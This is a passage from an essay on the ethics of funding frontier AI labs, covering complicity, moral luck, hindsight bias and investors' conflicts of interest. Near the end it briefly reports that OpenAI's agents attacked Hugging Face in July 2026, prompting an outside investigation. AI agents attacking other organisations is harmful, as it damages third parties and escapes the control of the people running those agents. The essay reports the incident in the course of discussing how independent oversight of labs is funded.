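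A strategic partner can also be more than an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin call people co-principals when their own acts make up part of the wrong. Microsoft chose the launch date of Bing's chatbot and released it as its own product, so if that launch was wrong, Microsoft committed the wrong itself. Amazon and Google also develop models that compete with Anthropic's, so each takes part in the race independently of its investments.

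### Tallinn, Wei Dai and the argument about policies

Tallinn concedes that critics can fairly object to his investing as a policy, if not as a single act. His concession draws on functional decision theory, which advises people to choose as if they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. For example, in a game where both players do well if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat, someone playing against an exact copy of themselves should cooperate, because the copy will do whatever they do. Similarly, if safety-minded investors think alike, each one who refuses to invest in effect refuses for the whole group.

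Tallinn had cited Wei Dai's decision not to invest in Anthropic as an example of this reasoning, but Wei Dai replied that it wasn't. Although he had proposed a closely related theory himself, he said he was very confused about how to apply such theories in practice. He doubted that human choices are linked closely enough for these theories to apply, and suspected that the only people whose decisions correlate with yours are something like copies of you in other possible universes. For decisions like this he relies mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics.

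Another participant added that someone who refuses only because of this theory has acted for a reason that most investors have never considered, so their choices wouldn't follow from it. Tallinn answered that he uses the term loosely, to mean the habit of thinking about how policies would apply to people in his position.

The two men were partly discussing different claims. One is a prediction that if Tallinn refuses, others like him will too, which Wei Dai has good reasons to doubt. The other is a claim about fairness, that if it would be wrong for all safety-minded investors to fund a lab, none of them can excuse himself by saying the rest will do it anyway. The fairness claim doesn't require any link between their decisions, and Parfit's argument about the torturers supports something like it. But it does assume that refusing is a better policy than investing, which Tallinn doubts.

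Wei Dai's own reasons for declining avoid most of this. He didn't want to signal approval, become biased, or take part in something he judged to increase the risk of a global catastrophe. The replaceability defence doesn't answer the first two reasons, because another investor could have replaced his money but not his name or his independence. The third reason is closer to Kutz's view, and persuades only people who think that taking part matters in itself.

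Tallinn agreed that investing can look like approval. This had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk. One critic suggested that investors with doubts about a start-up could publish them before investing, so that engineers considering jobs there would know what to watch for. Investors would risk little by doing this if founders really do value safety-minded backers, and it would make the investment much less of an endorsement.

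### Whether everyone with a pension is an accomplice

If participation is enough for complicity, the theories may seem to imply that almost everyone is complicit. Millions of people own a small share of a frontier lab, or of a company that funds one, through a pension. A theory that counts them as complicit along with the lab's founders looks absurd.

Kutz tries to avoid this by separating blame from the duty to repair. In a passage that Smith quotes, he writes that shareholders "have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock". But he thinks they should cover any damage the company can't pay for, in proportion to their holdings. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage and can pay only $1 trillion. Someone with $1,000 of its shares owns a billionth of the company and would owe $4,000. Current law limits that person's loss to the $1,000.

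Smith objects that most shareholders take part in the stock market rather than in any particular company. The buyer of an index fund can't leave out a company they dislike. Kutz regards fund managers as their clients' chosen representatives, but trustees often pick the manager of a pension scheme, and members may be unable to find out what the scheme owns. Smith thinks savers legally required to put money into a state fund are in a position more like duress. She concludes that ordinary shareholders are accountable only for what they gain from a company's wrongdoing.

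Kutz's view seems about right for someone with a pension, who might owe back some of the profit but wouldn't share the blame for a reckless launch. It fits Tallinn or Thrive badly, because they chose particular companies, met the founders and led funding rounds. As Smith points out, Kutz treats all shareholders alike, regardless of what they knew or could have done. Lepora and Goodin's theory handles these differences better, because it gives a score close to zero to a saver with no real choice and a negligible contribution, but not to a lead investor.

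### Refusing in order to keep one's hands clean

Suppose an investor declines to fund a lab, knowing that somebody else will fund it within the week. Critics say that such a refusal protects only the investor's own record. Gardner describes and favours a view on which everybody should care about reducing wrongdoing, whoever commits it, and it is self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. On this view, an investor who refuses, and so lets a more reckless one take their place, has made things worse to ease their own conscience.

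A safety-motivated AI investor has much the same choice as George, an unemployed chemist in Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George can have a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, a more enthusiastic scientist will take it and push the work further. Williams thought that adding up the results left out George's integrity, the connection between what he does and what he believes in. But integrity is a weaker reason to refuse when the stakes are higher, and few people would admire an investor for staying out if that made a global catastrophe more likely.

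Investors rarely know that a worse person would take their place, though. That belief is hard to check, and convenient for anyone who wants to invest. Gardner himself notes that people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's, so it often makes sense to attend to their own conduct first. A rule against funding what one believes is dangerous can be a sensible precaution for someone who doubts their own predictions.

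Wei Dai seems to think this way. When someone asked whether he regretted missing a roughly 350-fold return on an investment in Anthropic, he said no, partly because he finds it hard to identify people he could fund with confidence that they wouldn't do more harm than good. Refusing to invest also left him free to criticise the company without a stake in it.

On Gardner's view, failing to prevent a wrong can itself make someone an accomplice, though it often doesn't, because preventing other people's wrongs is usually more burdensome and achieves less. An investor who could have obtained a lab's written promise to hold back its most powerful models, but declined to invest to avoid being involved, would have to answer for not obtaining it.

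## What early funders could have known

Ignorance excuses a funder only if a careful person in the same position would also have been ignorant. This is hard to judge now because everyone knows that OpenAI became a leading lab, which changes how the evidence from 2017 looks. Whether a funder decided well is also a separate question from how the decision turned out. Parents who vaccinate a child, for example, have decided well even if the child turns out to have a rare allergy.

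### Moral luck

Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. A child runs in front of one driver, who can't stop in time and kills her. The other gets home safely. They were equally careless, but most people blame the first driver far more.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel uses a driver like this to show that we often judge people for things that depend largely on factors beyond their control. Most of us also believe that people deserve blame only for what they control, so it seems we must give up either that belief or those judgments. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" and expected it to sound like a contradiction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004).

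Nagel thinks luck matters even more when people take a large gamble. If the American Revolution had been a bloody failure, its leaders would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots. He writes that we can assess such a decision by what the person could have known at the time, but that "this is not the end of the story".

Williams's best-known example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams thought only success could justify the choice. If the painter turns out to have no talent, he was wrong to go, but if an injury stops him from painting, nobody will ever know whether he was. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, this argument is less successful than Nagel's, and it does seem odd that the painter's family has less to complain about because his pictures are good.

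Philosophers who deny that luck affects blame have to explain why the two drivers seem so different. One explanation is that the result changes only what we can know about a person's fault. The accident leads the police to inspect the first driver's brakes, while the second driver's neglect stays hidden. Similarly, OpenAI's success has led people to examine the 2017 grant closely, but few people look into grants to labs that failed.

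Michael Zimmerman argues that the first driver is responsible for more things, including a death, but isn't more to blame. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, argues that a decent person in the first driver's place would accept that he has a special connection to the death and would want to do something for the victim's family. On her view, luck affects what he should take responsibility for but not how bad his driving was.

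Other philosophers accept that luck can increase blame. Robert Hartman argues in *The Problem of Moral Luck*, a chapter of his book defending the idea, that the driver who kills really is more blameworthy.

The most useful reply for funders is Rosebury's *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* (1995), which denies that outcomes change what people deserve and treats trying to find things out as part of acting responsibly. On this view, a funder who made no effort to learn about the risks is at fault even if nothing goes wrong, and one who investigated properly may be blameless even if the lab later causes a disaster.

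### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and to estimate how likely each of four results had been. Some weren't told how the war ended. The others read that one of the four results had happened, which for most of them was false. The first group gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, compared with 57 percent among those who read that the British had won. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent.

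In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result. In a third, he asked them to guess how others who didn't know it had answered. Both times, people overestimated how likely the reported result would have seemed. People mostly don't notice this effect in themselves, which is called hindsight bias.

Later research supports the finding. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of about 0.6.

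Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, even when one knows what the odds were. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 in five experiments on medical choices and gambles. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would extend his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. Students rated the physician's decision to operate more highly when the man survived than when he died. But if survivors live to 70 on average, a patient can expect 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so operating was reasonable whether or not the man survived.

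The students had all the relevant information the physician had, so they could learn nothing about the quality of his reasoning from the patient's death. Most of the people Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't count, but still let outcomes affect their judgments. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the same bias, even among those who said outcomes should be ignored.

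Someone judging the 2017 grant today may overrate how predictable OpenAI's success was, and may think worse of the grant because of what followed. These biases can also work in funders' favor. If AI soon cured several major diseases, many people would credit OpenAI's first donors with foresight they may not have had. But hindsight can't explain every criticism of the grant, since some people objected to it within weeks.

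### Vicarious and OpenAI

Before Dustin Moskovitz supported OpenAI, he backed Vicarious, a company that wanted to build software that thinks and learns like a human. His investment firm led a $15 million round for Vicarious in August 2012 (Good Ventures, 2012), and he joined its board. Cari Tuna, who ran the foundation that was to receive the firm's profits, said, "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world." Her statement is an early version of the argument that safety-minded funders later made for Anthropic.

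People who worried about AI risk discussed the deal online in *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, where several doubted that the company had more than a good vision system and a fancy name for it. One asked how Peter Thiel, whose venture firm had also invested, could reconcile this investment with his donations to a charity concerned about superhuman AI. Someone suggested that owning a share might give him influence over the company's direction.

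Vicarious was well funded. By 2022 it had raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious* (2022). That is almost twice what OpenAI received in donations. But Clark (2022) noted in *Import AI 293* that Vicarious's approach took more inspiration from the human brain than most companies' did. Moskovitz has recalled that the small revenue from its later work on robots made it less attractive to investors.

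In 2022 Google's parent company, Alphabet, took over Vicarious and split it up. Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics company, took the business and most of the people it named, while a smaller team joined DeepMind with the co-founder Dileep George. George writes that they went "to accelerate progress toward AGI". So Moskovitz's investment eventually supplied researchers to a frontier lab, though nobody seems to blame him for it.

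The 2012 investment in Vicarious and the 2017 grant to OpenAI both paid for an attempt to build general AI, came with a board seat, and relied on trust in the founders. But the evidence that general AI might arrive soon was thinner in 2012. OpenAI also intended to publish much of its research, which could help its rivals, whereas Vicarious disclosed little. Another difference is that Open Philanthropy chose the 2017 grant, although the money was mostly Moskovitz's.

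These differences justify judging the grant somewhat more strictly, but they are much smaller than the difference in results. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy thought Vicarious might also be one of the few labs working seriously towards transformative AI, but it didn't have enough information to be confident. A few weeks later, a commenter wrote that people generally regarded Vicarious as "somewhere between a joke and a scam". If informed people couldn't agree on whether Vicarious was a serious contender, a funder could hardly have been sure which labs would succeed.

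A critic who says it was reckless to fund any lab that aimed at general AI should therefore say that funding Vicarious was reckless too. Vicarious's failure no more excuses its funders than getting home safely excuses the second driver. On Zimmerman's view, Moskovitz is responsible for more in OpenAI's case, but not necessarily more to blame.

Luck also matters less when a funder backs several labs. Suppose each of three labs independently has a 10 percent chance of becoming a leader. Someone who backs one has a 10 percent chance of helping to create a leading lab, while someone who backs all three has a 27 percent chance of helping to create at least one. Moskovitz backed Vicarious, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it makes sense to ask whether his general policy was wise as well as whether each payment was wise.

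### The warnings before the 2017 grant

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticised OpenAI within days of its launch. In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), he imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it's safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes his findings, Dr Amoral can copy them and skip the tests.

Alexander criticized OpenAI's plan to share its research widely, not the decision to fund a lab. But he also wrote that people in the field had given him the impression that competition was "heating up". He thought OpenAI might be a desperate attempt by careful people to keep pace with careless ones, and he hoped its founders knew something he didn't. Open Philanthropy listed his essay among the sources for its grant, so it knew about the worry.

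The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point more formally in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which a journal had accepted by December 2016. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. But he warned that openness about source code, science and perhaps capabilities could tighten competition just as advanced AI arrived, so that any lab that slowed down to work on safety would lose the race.

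Hibbard (2016) disagreed, answering Alexander directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* and saying that he wanted public opinion to turn against large, secret AI projects. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety were divided. A funder reading this in early 2017 would have found a serious warning about publication but no consensus, and nobody in these debates told donors to avoid OpenAI.

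Open Philanthropy's early disagreement with OpenAI about distributing AI widely shows that it took the warning about openness seriously. But in the main text of its grant page, it did not discuss whether $30 million might push OpenAI's competitors to hurry, and it expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial even without the partnership. It wrote that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant, so it may have considered the effect on competitors privately. A memo from 2016 or early 2017 that estimated this effect would be strong evidence that it had been careful.

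By 3 April 2017, readers were discussing *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, in which Benjamin Hoffman argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to take its time, and that a credible competitor made an arms race more likely. He wrote that he had discussed OpenAI with many people worried about AI risk and hadn't found one who would defend the original plan as their own view.

Hoffman published his essay after the grant, so Open Philanthropy can't be blamed for ignoring it. But he used arguments and facts that were already available, so the essay is good evidence that a thoughtful person could have seen the problem in March.

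The replies to Hoffman show that it was also reasonable to doubt him. One reader pointed out that Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab both existed before OpenAI, so this had never been a contest between two labs. Another, Andrew Schreiber, agreed that an arms race was starting but thought OpenAI had contributed very little to it compared with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program whose victory over a champion Go player had attracted enormous attention in Asia.

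### What was hard to foresee

Even Hoffman, the grant's sharpest early critic, didn't predict what happened. He thought it more likely that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI would do harm by drawing money and attention away from more useful safety research.

The technical path was especially hard to foresee. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in June 2017, three months after the grant. OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. In a 2017 comment on a copy of *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, someone who had worked at a machine-learning start-up wrote that most models still struggled with fairly simple language tasks. He couldn't imagine how solving such problems would suddenly produce a general superintelligence.

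The Microsoft investment would also have been difficult to predict, since Microsoft's own executives were still unenthusiastic ten months after the grant.

Open Philanthropy can't use all of this as an excuse, though. It paid so much partly because OpenAI might become extraordinarily important. The grant was worth most if OpenAI succeeded, but speeding OpenAI up would also be most dangerous in that case, so a funder who pays for that reason has to consider the consequences of success.

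A funder also doesn't have to predict exactly how a harm will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Britain's highest court held the employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, failing to foresee that the race would be about chatbots doesn't excuse a funder who could foresee that a new lab might hurry its rivals.

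### Investors in 2021

Anthropic's first investors had much better evidence. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including some who later founded Anthropic, showed that language models improved predictably as they grew. GPT-3 followed within months, and Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to it that September.

The investors could also see that OpenAI, the previous safety-minded lab, had gone in less than four years from receiving Open Philanthropy's grant as a nonprofit to licensing its best model to one of the world's largest companies. Criticism of OpenAI was growing too. One of the later posts linking to Hoffman's essay, from August 2020, was about whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the dangers of AI. An investor in May 2021 had good reason to ask what would stop Anthropic from going the same way.

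Some things were still hard to foresee in 2021, such as how popular ChatGPT would be and how strongly Google would react. But "we could not have known" is clearly a weaker defence for funders in 2021 than for those in 2017, even though the argument that others would have provided the money anyway is stronger.

### Fixing the date

To judge a funder fairly, one first fixes the date of the payment and lists only the evidence available then. One then asks what a careful funder would have believed and what they would have checked, and considers the result only after that. The table applies these steps to the three labs.

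| | Vicarious, August 2012 | OpenAI, March 2017 | Anthropic, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs that the lab might lead | An early vision system and well-connected founders | Top researchers and a reputation close to DeepMind's | Founders who had worked on GPT-3 |
| Warnings | General worries about superhuman AI | Alexander and Bostrom on openness and competition | The same, and OpenAI's commercial turn |
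| Hard to foresee | Whether its methods would work | The success of large language models, and Microsoft's money | The popularity of chatbots |
| Worth checking | What the board could do if the research became dangerous | The effect on rivals, publication rules, and who might invest later | A written policy on releasing the most capable models |
| Result | Alphabet bought it and split it up | A leading lab | A leading lab |

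Someone who already knows the last row will find it difficult to fill in the second honestly. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people showed less hindsight bias after thinking about how the opposite result could have come about. OpenAI's failure is easy to imagine, because Musk stopped paying in 2017 and the lab might have run out of money before it had a language model worth selling.

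How much a funder should check depends on the stakes and the cost of checking. Six months of work by an independent researcher might have cost $75,000, or 0.25% of the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy visited OpenAI and spoke to other labs and safety organisations, which is more than many donors do. But two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI, so an outside opinion on the risk of a race would have been especially valuable.

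Moskovitz has suggested, when discussing scandals rather than AI grants, that people will keep missing scandals because there are often no "smoking guns", and that perhaps they shouldn't blame themselves so much. He's right that even careful people miss things, but a funder who may be adding to a very large risk shouldn't wait for proof before asking questions.

By this test, Open Philanthropy's decision to give OpenAI money in 2017 was defensible, but it did not publicly discuss how rivals would respond. Whether that omission was a fault depends on what Open Philanthropy considered in private.

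### An unfinished result and new warnings

The early funders may look wise if advanced AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial, or reckless if it causes a catastrophe, but the evidence they had in 2017 will be the same either way. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that results affect blame should therefore withhold part of their judgement until the outcome is known. Nagel points out that one can still say in advance how the verdict will depend on the result. For example, parents running upstairs to a baby they left in a filling bath know what they will have done if the baby has drowned. People can already judge how carefully the funders decided, because those decisions have been made.

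Events after March 2017 can't make the original decision worse, but they matter in judging what the funders did next. By the time Microsoft invested in 2019, Open Philanthropy had two more years of evidence about where OpenAI was heading, and so had a stronger duty to ask whether its reasons for the partnership still held.

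## How a financial stake biases judgement

A funder who has to keep judging whether a lab still deserves support may find it hard to do so honestly after buying part of the lab. Such a funder has a conflict of interest, which means having a duty to judge something impartially while also having a personal interest in the outcome. Someone can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong. For example, a judge whose brother is on trial has one even if she would have ruled fairly.

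### What owning shares can do to a funder

People often come to believe what suits them without noticing. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what a judge would award and earned a bonus for being close. When people learned their roles before reading, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,600 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. So an investor who examines a lab's safety before buying shares can probably judge it better than one who examines it afterwards.

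Tallinn thinks venture investors tend to deny that AI could be catastrophic, mainly because they almost never meet a start-up that does more harm than good, but also because admitting the risk makes it harder to raise money.

A stake can also make a funder reluctant to criticise the company. Public criticism may lower the value of the funder's shares, end its access to the company's leaders, and lead people to ask why it invested. Wei Dai cited avoiding this kind of bias as one reason for not investing in Anthropic.

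Investors who also fund philanthropy can favour grantees who don't threaten the company they have invested in. They might pay for research that makes a lab's models more reliable but not for a campaign to stop the lab training new ones. Grantees may censor themselves without being threatened if they suspect that criticism would cost them their next grant. This self-censorship is hard to detect because a report that nobody wrote leaves no trace, but drafts that became milder while an organisation was raising money would be good evidence of it.

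A stake in one lab can distort a funder's view of other labs too. Someone with Anthropic shares has a reason to judge Anthropic leniently and to welcome a damning report on OpenAI.

### Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

On its 2017 page about the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as its two technical advisers at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders, so the conflict of interest was personal rather than financial.

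The ties mattered because Open Philanthropy had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable labs "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It saw the ties as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. That's plausible, because people tell friends things they wouldn't tell strangers, but it is also harder to refuse a friend or to conclude that a friend's employer is dangerous. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing the ties, since outsiders might not otherwise have known to ask about them. According to a later critic, it decided the same year to stop publishing most disclosures of this kind.

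The financial interest came later, through Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei. She took a senior job at OpenAI after he had joined its board, then co-founded Anthropic, and has held shares in both companies. In 2023 Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and worked with it on the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, mentions his marriage to Anthropic's president.

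When Karnofsky was moving into policy work, somebody asked whether he was among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI. He replied that he had a significant conflict of interest and couldn't get rid of it. He said his wife didn't plan to sell all her shares in the company she ran, partly because they carried important votes, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about the company even if she did. He added that his new role gave him no authority over grants, that he would pause AI worldwide if it were up to him, and that the measures he supported would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

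Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he takes significant responsibility for the rewrite that removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. He argues that a pause by one company would achieve little while the evidence of danger remained unclear, and that a policy should aim for the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

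Karnofsky also reports that under the old policy, Anthropic's risk assessments felt "subject to distortive pressures", because staff knew what would follow if they declared that a model had crossed a threshold. This is a candid account of motivated belief inside a company. He uses it to argue for looser commitments, but it supports having people with no stake do the assessments at least as well. The new policy moves towards outside review.

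A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people had written long replies without mentioning the author's financial interest. They should have mentioned it, but it may not have changed his mind. In 2023 he and METR were already proposing that such policies let a careful company carry on if its rivals did. But he was already married to Anthropic's president then, so his 2023 views don't show what he would have thought without that tie.

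### Grants from Moskovitz and Tallinn

Moskovitz and Tuna's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake in early 2025, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduces. Outsiders therefore can't check who decides whether to sell the shares or which causes will benefit.

The transfer also removes less of the conflict than it seems to. Suppose a nonprofit holds $5 billion of a lab's shares, and a pause in AI development would cut their value by 40 percent. The causes it funds would lose $2 billion. A donor who had always meant to give the shares away would care about that loss as much after the transfer as before. Still, Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic to slow down is evidence that neither the stake nor his earlier support had stopped him from speaking out.

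Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone can't show whether she's right, because a funder with no connection to Anthropic might also think her campaign was ineffective.

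Tallinn and Moskovitz have funded some of Anthropic's opponents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds for wealthy donors, lists 2026 grants of $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz to PauseAI Global, a separate organisation from Elmore's. Together these are about 2.4 percent of the $63.6 million the fund expected to distribute in the round. Tallinn also gave the Center for AI Safety $135,000, with up to $357,000 more if it raised matching funds, in the year it published its statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

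These grants disprove the claim that the investors fund only harmless work, but they don't show that the investors give critics as much as they would without shares. A better test would compare the investors' grants with those of donors who are equally worried about AI but have never owned part of a lab. Enough such donors would be hard to find, because so much of the money for AI safety has come from these two men.

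Tallinn doesn't choose his grantees alone. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that twelve people evaluated applications for him that year, three of them anonymously. One of the named evaluators was Zvi Mowshowitz, whose connection to Tallinn hasn't stopped him from criticising Anthropic. But the field is so small that even a critic like him has advised one of the company's first investors.

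### Charities waiting for Anthropic's money

Safety organisations may soon depend even more on money from the labs. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their shares to charity, and many employees plan to give as well. KSL reports that many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so charities have months to make a good impression. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with further shares, and a charity that keeps any of these shares becomes a shareholder.

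Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and describes it as likely to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has insisted that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

Anthropic's revised policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But as Transformer notes, Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees are socially close to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the organisations that might do the reviewing. A reviewer hoping for a donation might meet this standard and still hesitate to publish a harsh report.

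The work of checking AI labs already depends heavily on philanthropy, as the review of OpenAI's worst incident shows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. TNW warns that if donations come increasingly from AI shares, a fall in share prices would shrink the budget for checking the labs just when checking mattered more.

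This is mostly a forecast, because Coefficient Giving's money still comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. A fall in share prices might also mean that AI was advancing more slowly, leaving less to investigate. But a lab short of money might cut its own safety work first, in which case TNW would be right.

### The published rules

Grantmakers and evaluators have taken different approaches to these conflicts. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets detailed rules for its staff, including on gifts worth more than $50. Evaluators mostly have to decide whose money to accept. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, while Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists paid work for xAI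 and a small pilot project for Anthropic.

| Organisation | Main rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grant investigators update a list of relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and lawyers may recommend a second reviewer or recusal | The public summary doesn't mention the donors' own holdings |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Evaluators declare conflicts, and the group votes on them | The funders' shares |
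| METR | No money from AI companies or gifts from frontier-lab employees | Gifts from investors, and free use of the labs' models |
| Apollo Research | No pay that depends on the result, no extra grants from clients, and recusal of staff with a financial interest | The wish to be hired again |
| Epoch AI | Publishes a list of funders and paid work | Whether a client's money affects its choice of topics |

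Coefficient Giving now discourages its staff from serving on the boards of grantees, because a director owes loyalty to the grantee. Karnofsky held such a seat at OpenAI. Coefficient Giving suggests that staff become board observers instead, which avoids the divided loyalty but means they cannot vote.

METR has become stricter about donations from lab employees. Its founder once wrote that it was open to them, provided that senior decision-makers were excluded and the gifts made up less than half its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). The present rule is clearer, but it oddly bars an Anthropic engineer with a few shares from donating while allowing donations from Tallinn, who led the company's first funding round. He gave METR $775,000 in 2026 and promised up to $1.4 million in matching funds. METR's supporters also include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt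 invested in the same round.

In March 2026, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policies on donations from lab employees. They may have private rules, but these can't reassure the public.

### Evidence from medicine and from experiments on advice

The best evidence that money affects research comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

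The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were more likely to report adequate blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may come from choices that these measures don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving bad results unpublished. Companies may also simply sponsor studies of drugs that are more likely to work.

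These findings apply best to evaluators whom a lab pays to test its own model, because the lab can influence what they test and what they may publish. They apply less well to general grants from investors, who usually have no say in individual studies. AI evaluators have fewer agreed methods than drug researchers, which leaves more room for judgement and so for bias.

Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

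| Advisers' incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate by another $4. The people guessing allowed for some of this but not enough, and they earned less than those who hadn't heard about the conflict. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to mislead people they had warned, and also expected them to discount the advice.

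The experiment shows that disclosure can make advice worse, not that it usually does. The advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect, and the people they advised couldn't check the jar. Karnofsky's readers, by contrast, can examine his arguments, and he'll have to deal with many of those readers again. In a later experiment, *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it. This supports making funders disclose their holdings before they invest or award grants, while they can still decide differently.

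### Where the remedies fail

Disclosure also fails when it comes late. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and their agreement barred Epoch from disclosing this until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known who was paying.

Recusal works when one person in an organisation has a conflict of interest and others can take over, but it works badly when that person is the main donor, because employees know whose money they are spending. It would also have been difficult at Open Philanthropy in 2017, where the executive director had the closest ties to OpenAI.

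A donor can instead hand grant decisions to independent trustees. They are less independent if the donor picks them or can change their decisions. Tallinn selects the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, partly at random, and the fund wrote that in one earlier round funders could make final adjustments to the amounts. Trustees would be more independent if they had a fixed sum and a fixed term and could not be dismissed. They might still share the donor's outlook, because people who know enough about AI risk to do the job often come from the same community.

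Donors who give their stake away can no longer hope to profit from it personally, but the causes they care about may still depend on the share price. One Anthropic employee, who has pledged half of his shares to charity, argued that giving up all of them would hardly change his incentives, because his colleagues hold far more and would support many of the same causes. He thinks his friends and professional surroundings distort his thinking much more than his shares do. He may be right, but people are poor judges of what influences them, and he had a reason to prefer this conclusion. If donors sold their shares and put the money into something unrelated to AI before giving it away, the value of their donations would no longer depend on the share price.

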